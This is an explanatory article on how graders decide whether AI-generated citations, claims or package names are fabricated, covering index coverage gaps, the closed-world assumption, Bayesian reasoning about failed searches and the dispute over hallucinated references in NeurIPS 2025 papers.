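# Proving That a Source or Fact Does Not Exist When Grading AI Output as Fabricated

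## What does it mean to call a citation or claim fabricated?

A language model, the kind of computer program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, one fragment at a time, using patterns from a very large body of writing. Some of what it produces is fluent but false, which researchers call hallucination. A model may invent a court ruling, a statistic, or a reference to an article or book that nobody wrote. Researchers have measured invented references especially closely because each one names a particular document that someone can look for.

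A standard reference gives the authors, the title, the venue (a journal, conference or publisher) and the numbers that locate the work within the venue, as in Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, "Deep learning", *Nature*, volume 521, pages 436–444, 2015. Many references add an identifier, a registered code for one work, most commonly a DOI (digital object identifier). Biomedical articles often have a PubMed number as well, and manuscripts on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before or alongside formal publication, have an arXiv number.

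To check a reference, a grader (a person or a piece of software) looks these parts up in a bibliographic index, a searchable database of publication records. Crossref holds the records that publishers deposit when they register a DOI. PubMed covers medicine and biology. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar gather records from many places, and Google Scholar crawls the web for scholarly documents, but none of the five indexes is complete.

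### From "not found" to "does not exist"

Calling a citation fabricated asserts that the cited work does not exist anywhere, whether indexed or not. Citations are an appealing test because, as *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "A cited reference exists or it does not." But the grader knows only that certain searches on a certain day returned no match. From that unmatched reference, the grader infers that the work does not exist, and the inference can be wrong.

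An automated checker can flag real works as suspicious. In a small test, Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, ran 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a checker. It matched 93 and marked seven as suspicious. Tay then searched for the seven by hand and found that all were real works. Some records lacked a DOI, and others had a garbled title ("Cite Unseen" had become "Unseen"). A grader who relied only on the checker would have reported a fabrication rate of up to 7%, although the hand check found no fabrications. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, started with 464 candidate references and could verify only 30 as hallucinated.

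A factual claim raises the same difficulty. If a chatbot describes an event and the grader finds no record of it, the missing record is only evidence that the event did not happen to the extent that such an event would have left one.

### The possible verdicts

GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text and checks citations. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, illustrates the company's categories with versions of the LeCun reference. One version is correct. Another misspells the title as "Deep leaning", which makes it an erroneous reference because the work is real but a detail is wrong. A further version keeps the title but describes an article that does not exist, with "Samuel LeCun Jackson" as sole author, *Science & Nature* as the journal and 2021 as the date.

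This last version is close to what İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, calls a chimeric reference, whose elements are individually plausible and come partly from real publications but together describe a publication that does not exist. GPTZero's list includes a purer example, which credits Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba with a paper on "DeepFM", a method for predicting clicks on advertisements. The citation combines the title of one real paper with the author names, year and conference of another.

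Sometimes the grader finds no trace of the cited source. One entry on the list credits an article on avatars in virtual environments to John Smith and Jane Doe. GPTZero found no match for the title or the authors and no such article in the cited journal, and it found that the DOI and web link were fake. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which sorts the company's 100 examples by type of failure, classes this one as "total fabrication". Strictly, the grader's verdict is "no trace found", and how much that proves depends on where the grader looked.

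Some references can't be checked, for example because a database rejects the query or the entry contains too little text to search for. İlter separates these from references for which every lookup finished and found no close match, and uses another verdict, "unresolved", for works whose existence a manual search could neither confirm nor rule out. If graders can choose only "real" or "fabricated", they have to assign such cases to one of the two, and either choice affects the reported fabrication rate.

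### Four measures of a grader's accuracy

Suppose a grader examines 10,000 references, of which 500 are in fact fabricated. The numbers here are invented for the arithmetic.

| | In fact fabricated | In fact real | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Graded as fabricated | 450 | 380 | 830 |
| Graded as real | 50 | 9,120 | 9,170 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the true share of references that are fabricated, 500 of 10,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of fabricated references that the grader flags, 450 of 500, or 90%. Specificity is the share of real references that the grader accepts, 9,120 of 9,500, or 96%. The other 380 real references are false positives, so the false-positive rate is 4%. (Zhao and colleagues call a real reference that fails to match a false negative, because they treat a match as the positive result.) Precision is the share of flagged references that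 are fabricated, 450 of 830, or 54%.

So this grader, who is right about 96% of real references, reports a fabrication rate of 8.3% when the truth is 5%, and nearly half of the accusations are wrong. The general relation is

reported rate = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate).

If the base rate falls to 0.5% and the grader's skill stays the same, the grader catches 45 of 50 fabricated references and wrongly flags 398 of 9,950 real ones. Precision drops to about 10%, and the reported fabrication rate of 4.4% is almost nine times the true rate. When fabrication is rare, specificity matters far more than sensitivity, because nearly all the references are real and even a small error rate among them produces far more false positives than correct detections.

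### One reference under five definitions

All four measures depend on a definition of "fabricated", and researchers define it differently. Whether the first entry on GPTZero's list counts as fabricated depends on the definition used. In that entry, a paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences, cites "Webvoyager: Building an end-to-end web agent with large multimodal models", by John Doe and Jane Smith, with an arXiv number and the year 2024. A paper with a matching title exists, but John Doe and Jane Smith did not write it, and the arXiv number leads to a different article.

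Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, regarded a cited work as real if they found a work whose title and authors both matched or nearly matched. They classified a wrong journal name for a real article as an error, not a fabrication. The Webvoyager reference matches a real work's title but not its authors, so it counts as fabricated.

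Zhao and colleagues look only at titles. Their software compares the title in the reference with those in its indexes and accepts a sufficiently similar one, whoever the authors are. Here the title matches, and the reference never enters their pool of unmatched ones. (They would not have called it hallucinated on its own account in any case, since they reserve that word for the rise in unmatched references above the level before language models.)

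In a 2026 *Lancet* study of biomedical papers, Topaz and colleagues define fabricated references as those "whose claimed titles correspond to no existing publication" (quoted in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, 2026). If the work exists but the identifier is wrong, they count it as a reference error. Webvoyager would therefore be a reference error, but they would not have checked it, because they verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026).

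The verdict changes again under *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), which counts works that do not exist and also "substantial author-list mismatches", but ignores differences in year or venue and minor variants of a name. Both authors in the Webvoyager reference are wrong, which is a substantial mismatch. The paper's software, *RefChecker*, sends a reference to a closer check if fewer than 60% of its authors match a known paper, but Russinovich's documentation says this test applies only to references with three or more authors. The Webvoyager reference has two, so its misdirected arXiv number would trigger the closer check instead. In that check, a language model searches the web for a page dedicated to the cited work. If the model finds only a similar paper with other authors, the software can return "likely" fabricated. Its other verdicts are "uncertain" and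 "unlikely".

İlter considers a reference fabricated if nobody can find a publication with its title and authors and if its traceable parts belong to different real publications. The Webvoyager reference takes its title from one paper and its arXiv number from another, so it is chimeric and counts as fabricated. The only doubt is whether it meets the requirement that each part be plausible by itself, since the name John Doe barely does. İlter is more lenient when a reference leads to an identifiable real work and only alters the title or an author's name, and treats this as a metadata error, but replacing every author goes well beyond that.

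The reference is thus fabricated under three of the five definitions but not under the other two, though the facts about it are undisputed. There are other cases like it. According to GPTZero's own comments, twelve of its 100 entries have the title of a real paper. A rule that checks only titles would clear all twelve, and possibly more, since several other entries come close to a real title. It would also clear the worked example in *Testing Our Foundations*, one of the 30 references that the researchers there verified as hallucinated. That reference has the correct title and venue, but the authors it names, all prominent in the field, did not write the paper.

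Definitions can also be stricter than any of these five. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, counts a reference as hallucinated if it leaves out one legitimate author or adds an unrelated one. A stricter definition can greatly increase the reported fabrication rate. In April 2023, Walters and Wilder collected 222 references from GPT-3.5 and 414 from GPT-4, and graded 55% and 18% of them as fabricated. Among the real references, 43% and 24% had at least one substantive error, such as a wrong year or page number. If Walters and Wilder had counted those as fabricated too, the rates would have been about 74% and 38%. Both models are old now, and the search tools that Tay tested invented nothing, but the stricter definition would raise the rate for any model that makes such errors.

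### The dispute over NeurIPS 2025

GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at the conference and published 100 citations that it called confirmed hallucinations. It reports that these appeared in 51 papers in one part of its article and 53 in another. The company says it found hundreds of hallucinated citations, but it doesn't say how many references it scanned. We can therefore calculate the share of scanned papers on the list (53 of 4,841, or 1.1%) but not the share of references that were hallucinated.

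GPTZero's definition covers how a citation was produced as well as whether the source exists. It counts citations that "likely resulted from the use of generative AI", and accepts dropped or added authors and paraphrased titles as signs of this. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, an earlier report by Esau, Shmatko and colleagues, used a narrower definition that excluded any citation whose title and authors clearly matched a real source, however wrong the other details were. The NeurIPS list includes a citation of a real paper, "MuSR", that omits two authors, adds one and gives the wrong conference. Three of the four cited authors are correct, so Walters and Wilder would probably have called the citation an error rather than a fabrication.

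GPTZero says that its tool catches 99 of 100 flawed citations, which is a claim about sensitivity. It gives no figure for the false-positive rate but concedes that it is "higher" because the tool flags anything it cannot verify online, including archival and unpublished documents. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports a further claim that the tool is more than 99% accurate. Overall accuracy is not very informative here, because if one reference in 200 is fabricated, a grader who accepts everything is 99.5% accurate. The ICLR scan is more informative. The tool flagged 90 of 300 papers, and people at the company confirmed a hallucination in 50 of those 90, or about 56%. For NeurIPS, too, a member of the company's machine-learning team checked every flagged citation by hand. The precision of the published list therefore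 depends more on these human checks than on the software, and outsiders can repeat them because the list gives each citation with a comment.

In the statement that Goldman prints, the NeurIPS board did not contest any particular entry. It said that working out the implications would take "significantly more effort", and that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might, for example, have given a model a partial description of a source and asked for a formatted entry. One case on the list lends this some support. "AutoSciDACT" cited a work that does not exist, but its authors told GPTZero that a mistake had occurred in generating the reference and supplied the one they had meant, a real paper with the same first author but a different title and arXiv number. Their explanation does not change GPTZero's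 verdict on the reference, but it weakens any inference from the reference to the research.

Others thought the board was too relaxed. The title of a 2026 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *machine learning research is not serious research*, mocked the board's reply. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) was stricter for its own 2026 conference. Its *Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References* says that a fabricated citation compromises the integrity of the whole document, and the organisers rejected papers with such citations without further review. Under an update to the statement, the affected papers go through the normal resubmission process.

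## When does a failed search show that something does not exist?

GPTZero's staff checked every flagged NeurIPS citation by hand, but a person's failed search is the same kind of evidence as a program's. How much it proves depends on what was searched. Someone who reads a journal issue's whole contents page without finding an article knows that the article is not in that issue. A Google Scholar search for the title that returns no match proves much less, because nobody has a list of the works that Google Scholar lacks.

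The contents page is a complete register, meaning a list of every item of some kind. Registers are often complete because an item counts only once it is entered. A string of characters becomes a DOI when an agency registers it, and Python code becomes a public package when someone uploads it to the Python Package Index (PyPI). But a report or article, such as a working paper, exists as soon as somebody has written it, even if no list includes it. Because no list is sure to include every report, reading one to the end can't confirm that a particular report was never written.

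### The closed-world assumption

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave the name "closed-world assumption" to the rule that a statement is false if it does not follow from what the database contains. For example, if an airline's database has no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103, the user concludes that the flight does not connect them. Under the open-world assumption, the missing entry leaves the question open.

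Reiter also gives a table of four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C), in which a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Under the closed-world assumption, c and d do not teach B. Under the open-world assumption, the table can't establish who does not teach B, because it lists only who teaches whom. To answer that, someone would have to enter the eight negative facts as well, and in a large database the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones. The closed-world assumption saves that work, but Reiter warns that it "presumes total knowledge about the domain". If the person who filled in the table did not know whether a teaches C, the missing entry would still be taken to mean that a does not.

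The rule can contradict the data. Suppose a catalogue records only that a report came out in either 1994 or 1995. Neither year follows from that record, so under the rule both are false, although the record implies that one is correct. Reiter proves that this contradiction cannot arise in a consistent database without such either-or statements.

A grader who marks every unmatched reference as fabricated is making the closed-world assumption, usually without stating it, that anything missing from a bibliographic index does not exist. The assumption works for an airline's list of flights because the airline schedules them itself, but no index controls what people write, so a real source can be missing from it.

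### Invented software packages

The closed-world assumption is nearly correct for hallucinated package names. Packages are pieces of ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript), and language models that write code sometimes call for packages that do not exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 code samples and collected 2.23 million package names from them. They counted a name as hallucinated if it was missing from lists of everything on PyPI and npm on 10 January 2024. They found 440,445 hallucinations (19.7%), which included 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

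Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and found rates of 3.6% to 5.0%. The one open-weight model was no longer an outlier.

A package registry lists every package that can be installed from it, so if a name is missing, the install command fails. Yet Churilov had to lower every model's hallucination rate by about a fifth after finding mistakes in earlier versions of the paper, which had relied on package lists from 2025. For one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the count of hallucinated mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 that Churilov removed, 51 referred to packages that already existed when the model named them but were missing from the old lists. Another 189 came from correct code. A Python program loads a package under a module name, which can differ from the name in the registry: a programmer installs "PyYAML"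 but writes "import yaml". Searching a list of package names for the module name can therefore fail even though the package exists. Most of the rest were strings that are not valid package names in any registry.

The errors came from using an old copy of the list and looking up the wrong string; the registries themselves were complete. Churilov therefore replaced the lists with live queries, using two methods for each registry. A name counts as absent only if both methods return "not found" in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If the methods disagree, or a server returns an error, the verdict is "unknown". Of the 2,464 different names Churilov checked this way, 161 belonged to packages older than the model's answer, 21 stayed unknown, and 2,282 had not existed when the models produced them.

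The last group needs the past tense because an invented name can become real. In an attack known as slopsquatting, someone registers a package name that models keep inventing and waits for programmers to install it. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1%) had been registered, at least one of them with malware. A grader who looked up those 25 names afterwards without checking when they were registered would have passed them all as real. A grader can also wrongly mark a name as invented because its package has been removed. At least 23 names that the models suggested had once hosted malware that the registries later took down.

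Spracklen and colleagues called their rates a lower bound because they knew that their lists might already contain malicious packages under hallucinated names. That accounts only for errors that make the rates too low, whereas Churilov's corrections were all for errors that make them too high. A failed search also shows only that a name is missing from the particular register searched. Socket, a software-security company, reports that 8.7% of the hallucinated Python names in the study by Spracklen and colleagues were real JavaScript packages on npm. Those names are still wrong in a Python program, but they are in use elsewhere. Only 0.17% matched packages deleted from PyPI between 2020 and 2022, so recent deletions explain very little of the total.

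### What the DOI registry settles

The DOI registry is the nearest equivalent for scholarly works. Crossref is only one of twelve agencies that register DOIs, so a search of its records alone can miss a valid DOI. Entering the DOI at doi.org covers all twelve. If doi.org returns "not found", the string is not a registered DOI at that moment.

A DOI that fails a lookup may still be the string that the publisher printed on the article. Crossref's *How do I spot a fake "DOI"?* (2025) explains that publishers sometimes display DOIs they have not registered. This happens often with OJS, a software platform for running journals, which assigns DOIs automatically but may not send them to the registration agency. Unpaid fees can also delay registration. Crossref calls these DOIs "unregistered" and separates them from fake DOI-like strings, which come from organizations that are not registration agencies.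 If the publisher registers the DOI later, the lookup will succeed. Some DOIs will never be registered, such as the identifiers starting in 10.5555 that İlter found in references. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) displays these as DOIs in its digital library although nobody has registered them.

*Identifying and correcting invalid citations due to DOI errors in Crossref data* (Cioffi, Coppini and colleagues, 2021) measured how often a failed DOI lookup later succeeds. The researchers retried 1,223,295 citations whose DOIs had failed to resolve months earlier, and 57,196 (about 5%) worked without any change. Another 141,809 (11.6%) worked once software had removed stray characters, such as a final full stop or a web address stuck to the end. The researchers checked 193 of these repairs by hand and confirmed 191.

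Most of the other DOIs still failed, but a grader cannot conclude from this that the cited works are fabricated. A real 2008 paper by van der Maaten and Hinton appears 118 times in the data of Cioffi and colleagues, each time with the same nonexistent DOI. The paper has no DOI, so there is no correct one to substitute. Most of the 118 cases trace back to bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, where the researchers suspect a processing error.

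A working identifier does not prove that the cited work exists either. Two of the fabricated references that İlter found carry the correct arXiv number of the paper they distort. One of them has the number of a real paper on a method called Self-Refine, but gives an invented list of authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. The registry can show that the identifier exists, but the grader has to compare the title and authors to find out whether the cited work does.

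### Looking where the work ought to be

There is no register of everything ever written, but a reference usually places a work in a smaller collection, such as a journal. In WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*, Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference and discovery services at Michigan State University Libraries, said she cannot prove definitively that an article does not exist, but she can say "here's where I'd expect to find it, and I'm not seeing it".

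If the article were real and the reference correct, the article would be in volume 12, issue 3 of the named journal. The contents page of that issue lists everything in it, and the article is not there, so no article fits the reference as written. The grader can answer an open-ended question this way by checking one list, but only if they see the whole list. A journal's website may leave out a supplement or its oldest issues.

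Finding nothing in the expected place shows only that the source does not exist as written, since a real article cited with the wrong year would also be missing there. Such errors were common in the references to real works that Walters and Wilder collected. The grader still has to search for the title and authors elsewhere.

One of İlter's cases shows both steps. A survey paper cites "ContrastiveMix", a work on understanding spoken language, as a long paper by Lin, Chen and Liu at NAACL 2024, a conference on computational linguistics. The conference did publish a ContrastiveMix paper that year, but it is a short paper by Do, Lee and Hwang on retrieving documents across languages. The cited paper's absence from NAACL 2024, where it should have appeared, rules out the reference as written, and the near match shows which real paper the reference distorts.

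Other searches produce no such explanation. One entry attributes a demonstration paper about IndicTrans to an author named "The AI Guy". İlter calls a reference like this fabricated only if searches by title, author and venue all fail and no real work can be found that the entry might be garbling, and even then says "likely". This standard is demanding, because if one part of a reference to a real work is wrong, another part will usually still lead to it.

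### Documents that exist in one copy

Checking where a source should appear works well for journal articles because a real article leaves traces on the publisher's website and in library catalogues, indexes and the reference lists of later articles. A letter in an archive may exist in only one copy, in a box whose contents the catalogue doesn't list individually, so the letter could exist even if a catalogue search fails.

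*AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* quotes Sarah Falls, who leads researcher engagement at the Library of Virginia, as saying that for her staff "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". The library estimates that ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, and some of these cite unique primary documents. Falls expects that the library will have to limit the time its staff spend on verification. Some searches will therefore end before anyone has looked everywhere the document could be.

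The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs its own archives, warns about the same problem in its *Important notice*. A reference may lead nowhere because the citation is incomplete, another institution holds the document, or a chatbot invented it, and only the last of these is fabrication. The notice suggests looking into the reference's administrative history, which presumably means finding out which office would have produced the document and how the archive would have numbered it. This is again an argument from expected location, but it takes someone who knows the institution well.

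Some invented archival references are easier to expose than others. The ICRC warns that chatbots make up catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. Archivists can check a catalogue number against their own inventory, which should list every number they have assigned. A real platform or journal would leave many traces, so finding none is evidence that it does not exist. Vergano names two such inventions, the "Journal of International Relief" and the "International Humanitarian Digital Repository". A plausible description of a letter is harder to disprove if it includes no number or named collection, because the archivist does not know where to look.

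### The probability of fabrication after a failed search

Without a complete register, a failed search can only change the probability that an item is fabricated. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change. Let *b* be the base rate and *d* the share of real works that the search finds. Assume for now that a search never finds a fabricated item.

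An item can go unfound in two ways. It is fabricated, with probability *b*, in which case the search is certain to fail. Or it is real, with probability 1 − *b*, and the search misses it, with probability 1 − *d*. The probability of fabrication is the first possibility as a share of both:

P(fabricated | not found) = *b* / [*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*)].

If 20% of references are fabricated and a search finds 90% of real works, the probability that a reference is fabricated when the search fails to find it is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.20 / 0.28, or 71%. The table shows this case and three others as counts out of 100,000 references.

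| Base rate | Real works found | Fabricated, not found | Real, not found | Probability that an unfound item is fabricated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 90% | 20,000 | 8,000 | 71% |
| 20% | 50% | 20,000 | 40,000 | 33% |
| 0.14% | 90% | 140 | 9,986 | 1.4% |
| 0.14% | 99.9% | 140 | 100 | 58% |

Walters and Wilder reported a fabrication rate close to 20% for GPT-4's references, while İlter estimated a rate of 0.14% for the reference lists of 50 recent survey papers. The same failed search can justify a fairly confident verdict that a chatbot's reference is fabricated but is very weak evidence against a survey paper's reference, because almost 99 of every 100 unfound survey references would be real. Even if the search missed one real work in a thousand, the odds that an unfound survey reference was fabricated would be close to even.

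The same rule is easier to use with odds. A failed search multiplies the odds of fabrication by 1 / (1 − *d*). This factor is 2 for a search that finds half of real works, 10 for one that finds 90%, and 1,000 for one that finds 99.9%. At a base rate of 20%, the odds start at 1 to 4, and a factor of 10 raises them to 2.5 to 1. At a base rate of 0.14%, they start at about 1 to 713, and even a factor of 1,000 raises them only to 1.4 to 1.

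To be 95% sure before calling anything fabricated, a grader needs a search that finds 98.7% of real works when the base rate is 20%. At a base rate of 0.14%, the search must find 99.993%, missing no more than about one real work in 13,500. The closed-world assumption sets *d* at 100%, which is right for a current list of package names but wrong for Google Scholar. With *d* at 100%, the formula gives certainty at any base rate above zero.

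Marcyk's experience illustrates how the weight of a failed search depends on the base rate of invented citations. She told WKAR that before ChatGPT she "could be relatively certain" that a citation someone sent her existed somewhere, even if it was hard to get hold of. A failed search then mostly meant that she had not yet looked in the right place. The same failed search is now stronger evidence against a citation because more of the citations people bring are invented.

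### What the grader must know to use the formula

The grader needs a base rate of fabrication for the particular set of items, because one from elsewhere may be badly wrong. For example, the Library of Virginia's 15% would not work because it is the share of emailed questions that come from ChatGPT, and only some of those contain an invented source. In many studies the base rate is what the researchers want to measure, but they can still try a range of values. If a search finds 90% of real works, an unfound reference has a 34% chance of being fabricated at a base rate of 5%, and a 91% chance at a base rate of 50%. A range that wide is a good reason not to treat a failed search as proof of fabrication.

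The grader also has to know how often the search finds real works of the same kind. This can be measured by running the identical search on works known to exist. The sample must come from somewhere other than the index being tested, since an index contains every work drawn from it and the search would look better than it is. An average over all kinds of work can also mislead, because indexes cover journal articles much better than reports or theses. Suppose 20% of the references of each kind are fabricated, and the search finds 99% of real articles but only half of real reports. An unfound article then has a 96% probability of being fabricated, and an unfound report has a 33% probability. Searching a second index can add further evidence. If each search finds 90% of real works and their misses are independent, failing to find a work in either index multiplies the odds of fabrication by 100.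 The actual increase is smaller because a work missing from one index is often missing from the next.

Finally, a search does sometimes "find" a fabricated item. If *s* is the share of fabricated items that go unfound, the formula becomes

P(fabricated | not found) = *sb* / [*sb* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*)].

When the grader marks every unfound item as fabricated and accepts the rest as real, *s* is the grader's sensitivity, *d* is its specificity, and the result is its precision. In İlter's audit, the first automated pass classed eight of the 13 fabricated references as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. A grader that counted partial matches as found would accept those eight as real and catch only the other five, so *s* would be 38%, and the precision in the first row of the table would drop from 71% to 49%. Thirteen cases are too few for a reliable estimate of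 *s*, but they show that the effect can be large.

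## Which real works are most likely to be graded as fabricated?

The share of real works that a search finds, *d* in the formula, varies greatly by kind of work. Some works have no record in any index the grader uses. Others have a record, but its title or author names do not match the reference, or it is on a website the grader's software cannot access. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* tested five automated checkers, which each flagged between 20 and 53 of 71 real references, and lists limited database coverage among the causes.

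### Reports, theses, book chapters and working papers

Grey literature means documents that organisations issue outside journals and commercial publishing, such as a charity's report or a ministry's statistics. The organisation usually puts the file on its website without registering a DOI, and no publisher sends a record to Crossref. If the organisation later rebuilds the site, the link in the reference fails as well. The grey literature that İlter's automated rules failed to recognise was mostly blog posts, technical reports, theses and model cards (developers' descriptions of AI models). A grader is more likely to find such a document through the organisation's own publication list or an archived copy of its website.

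Library catalogues largely serve as an index for books. Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, searches the local catalogue and then WorldCat, which combines the catalogues of libraries around the world. According to beSpacific's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*, when the WorldCat search fails, Kristan considers that the item may be a zine, a broadcast or something else that libraries rarely catalogue. If it is supposed to be a traditional book, though, Kristan suspects AI, because libraries would normally have catalogued it.

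A search for the title of a chapter in an edited book can find nothing even when hundreds of libraries own the book. Catalogues often describe only the whole volume, and some publishers register one DOI for the book and none for its chapters. A grader can instead search for the book's title and look for the chapter in the table of contents, which lists every chapter.

A thesis may be listed only in the university's own repository or a national thesis database. Many authors later turn the thesis into a book with a new title, and a reference that combines the book's title with the thesis's date matches neither record exactly. Some authors also delay releasing the text for several years, although the repository may show the title in the meantime.

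Working papers can be mistaken for fabrications because they change. Economists, for example, may circulate a paper for years, revise the title and then publish it in a journal with an extra author. A reference to the first version can be correct in every detail and still match nothing, because the index lists only the last version. İlter found some of the unmatched works under later titles.

A real arXiv paper can look fabricated if its title changed between versions. The arXiv number stays the same, but its page shows the latest title, so a program that checks a reference with the older title will report a mismatch, just as it would for an invented title with a real arXiv number. The grader can tell the two apart by checking the earlier versions, which arXiv keeps.

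Researchers could measure how well an index covers these classes by checking it against a complete list of each: a university's register of doctorates for theses, the contents pages of a publisher's edited books for chapters, and an institute's numbered series for working papers.

### Works in languages other than English

OpenAlex is missing many articles from Chinese journals. *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) searched OpenAlex for the 1,987 journals in the 2023 edition of *A Guide to the Core Journals of China*, a list compiled under Peking University Library, and found 734 (37%). To measure how many of those 734 journals' articles were in OpenAlex, the study treated the database of Wanfang Data, a Chinese company that employs one of the researchers, as the complete list. Wanfang has about 6.45 million articles from these journals, and OpenAlex has about 1.55 million,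 or 24%.

| Subject | Core Chinese journals in OpenAlex | Articles from those journals in OpenAlex |
|---|---:|---:|
| Biological sciences | 70% | 31% |
| Medicine and health | 64% | 19% |
| Industrial technology | 34% | 27% |
| Economics | 30% | 21% |
| History and geography | 24% | 9% |
| Literature | 8% | 10% |
| All subjects | 37% | 24% |

The 24% excludes the 1,253 journals that the researchers could not find in OpenAlex. If those journals publish about as much as the others, OpenAlex has roughly a tenth of the articles in China's core journals. With *d* at 10%, a failed search raises the probability of fabrication only from a base rate of 20% to 22%.

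This calculation probably exaggerates the problem for the works people tend to cite, since widely cited articles are more likely to have a record. It also covers only one language in one index, so it gives no figure for Japanese or Spanish articles, or for Google Scholar.

The year of publication also matters, because OpenAlex's coverage of the 734 journals is best for 2000 to 2015 and lower for older and newer articles. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, traced much of this to CNKI, China's largest bibliographic database. From 2003 to 2011, CNKI supplied 60–70% of OpenAlex's records of papers from China, but its share fell to 34.7% by 2014 and to almost nothing by 2016. More than 94% of the Chinese articles that Zhang and colleagues found in OpenAlex came from its predecessor, Microsoft Academic Graph, which closed in 2021. A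 real Chinese article from 2022 is therefore harder to find in OpenAlex than one from 2010, even though recent work is usually easier to find online.

Even when a real work has a record, the record may give the wrong language. Zheng and colleagues checked a sample of CNKI papers that OpenAlex labels as English and found that 99% were in Chinese. OpenAlex judges the language from the title and abstract, which Chinese journals often also supply in English. A grader who limits the search to Chinese-language works would miss these mislabelled papers. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) compared the labels on records that appear in both OpenAlex and Web of Science, a commercial index. Chinese was the fifth most common language by Web of Science's labels, but OpenAlex labelled only 394 of the articles as Chinese.

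Names and venues cause further mismatches. For 1,621 of the CNKI papers, OpenAlex lists the first author but omits the others. If a reference correctly lists four authors, only 25% of them match such a record, well below the 60% at which *RefChecker* sends a reference to a closer check. OpenAlex also irregularly spells the titles of Chinese journals in pinyin (Chinese written in Latin letters). Zhang and colleagues searched by hand for 20 journals under various spellings and found none.

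Some records do not name the journal. OpenAlex has a 2009 article from the *Chinese Journal of Geophysics*, "Can rock magnetic fabric reveal strain?", but the journal field is empty. A search for the title would find the article, but a grader who reads through OpenAlex's list of that journal's articles will not see it. To rule out an article by reading a full list, a grader needs the journal's own contents page, which for many journals is on a national or regional platform such as CNKI, J-STAGE in Japan or SciELO in Latin America.

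### A Japanese working paper, step by step

In this invented example, an article in English cites "Sato, K. (2011), Regional banks and small-business finance after the earthquake, Working Paper 14", from a research institute at a Japanese university. The paper is in Japanese and is titled *Shinsai-go no chiiki ginkō to chūshō kigyō kin'yū*. The English title is the citing author's translation. In 2013 Sato published a revised version in a Japanese journal as *Saigai to kashidashi kankei*, with the official English title "Disasters and lending relationships".

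The institute does not register DOIs for working papers, so the grader has no identifier to look up. The grader then searches for the title in Crossref and OpenAlex. Only the citing author has ever used this English title, so the search returns other people's papers on banks and earthquakes. A checker that compares only titles stops here and reports "not found". A grader who looks at the closest results may reach the worse conclusion that the reference is chimeric, because its title resembles that of one paper and its author's surname appears on another.

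Searching by author doesn't help much. Sato is one of the most common surnames in Japan, some databases spell it Satoh, and the K could stand for Kenji or Keiko. The Japanese characters would narrow the search, but the reference doesn't include them.

The institute's website is the best place to look. If it lists the whole series, number 14 will appear with Sato's name and the year 2011, and a machine translation of the title is enough to confirm the match. Searching the website for the English title will find nothing. The institute may also have removed the paper once the journal published it. A gap between numbers 13 and 15 would then suggest that a paper once existed, but it wouldn't show which one.

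That leaves the journal version, which the grader may find on J-STAGE. Its title, year and venue differ from those in the reference. Walters and Wilder's rule requires both the title and the authors to match, so under it the journal version is a different work. Someone who reads Japanese could check it for a footnote that mentions the working paper. If there is none, and the institute's list doesn't help, the right verdict is "unresolved".

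Searching for the translated title fails in Crossref, OpenAlex and J-STAGE for the same reason, so the second and third failures add almost no evidence to the first. A grader could easily overrate them by counting each one separately.

### Old print works

In 1887 the Czech physician Jaroslav Hlava published a paper on dysentery. Its title began "O úplavici", which means "About dysentery", and someone who did not know Czech took this for the author's name. *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem* (Ojala, 2026) recounts that nobody corrected the error until 1938. Until then, anyone who looked for other works by "O. Uplavici" was looking for a person who did not exist, although the paper was real.

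Articles published long before DOIs existed may still lack one, because many of their publishers have closed. Old references also tend to abbreviate journal names and leave out article titles, so a title search has nothing to match. If no library has scanned the work, the only trace of it online may be in the reference lists of later works.

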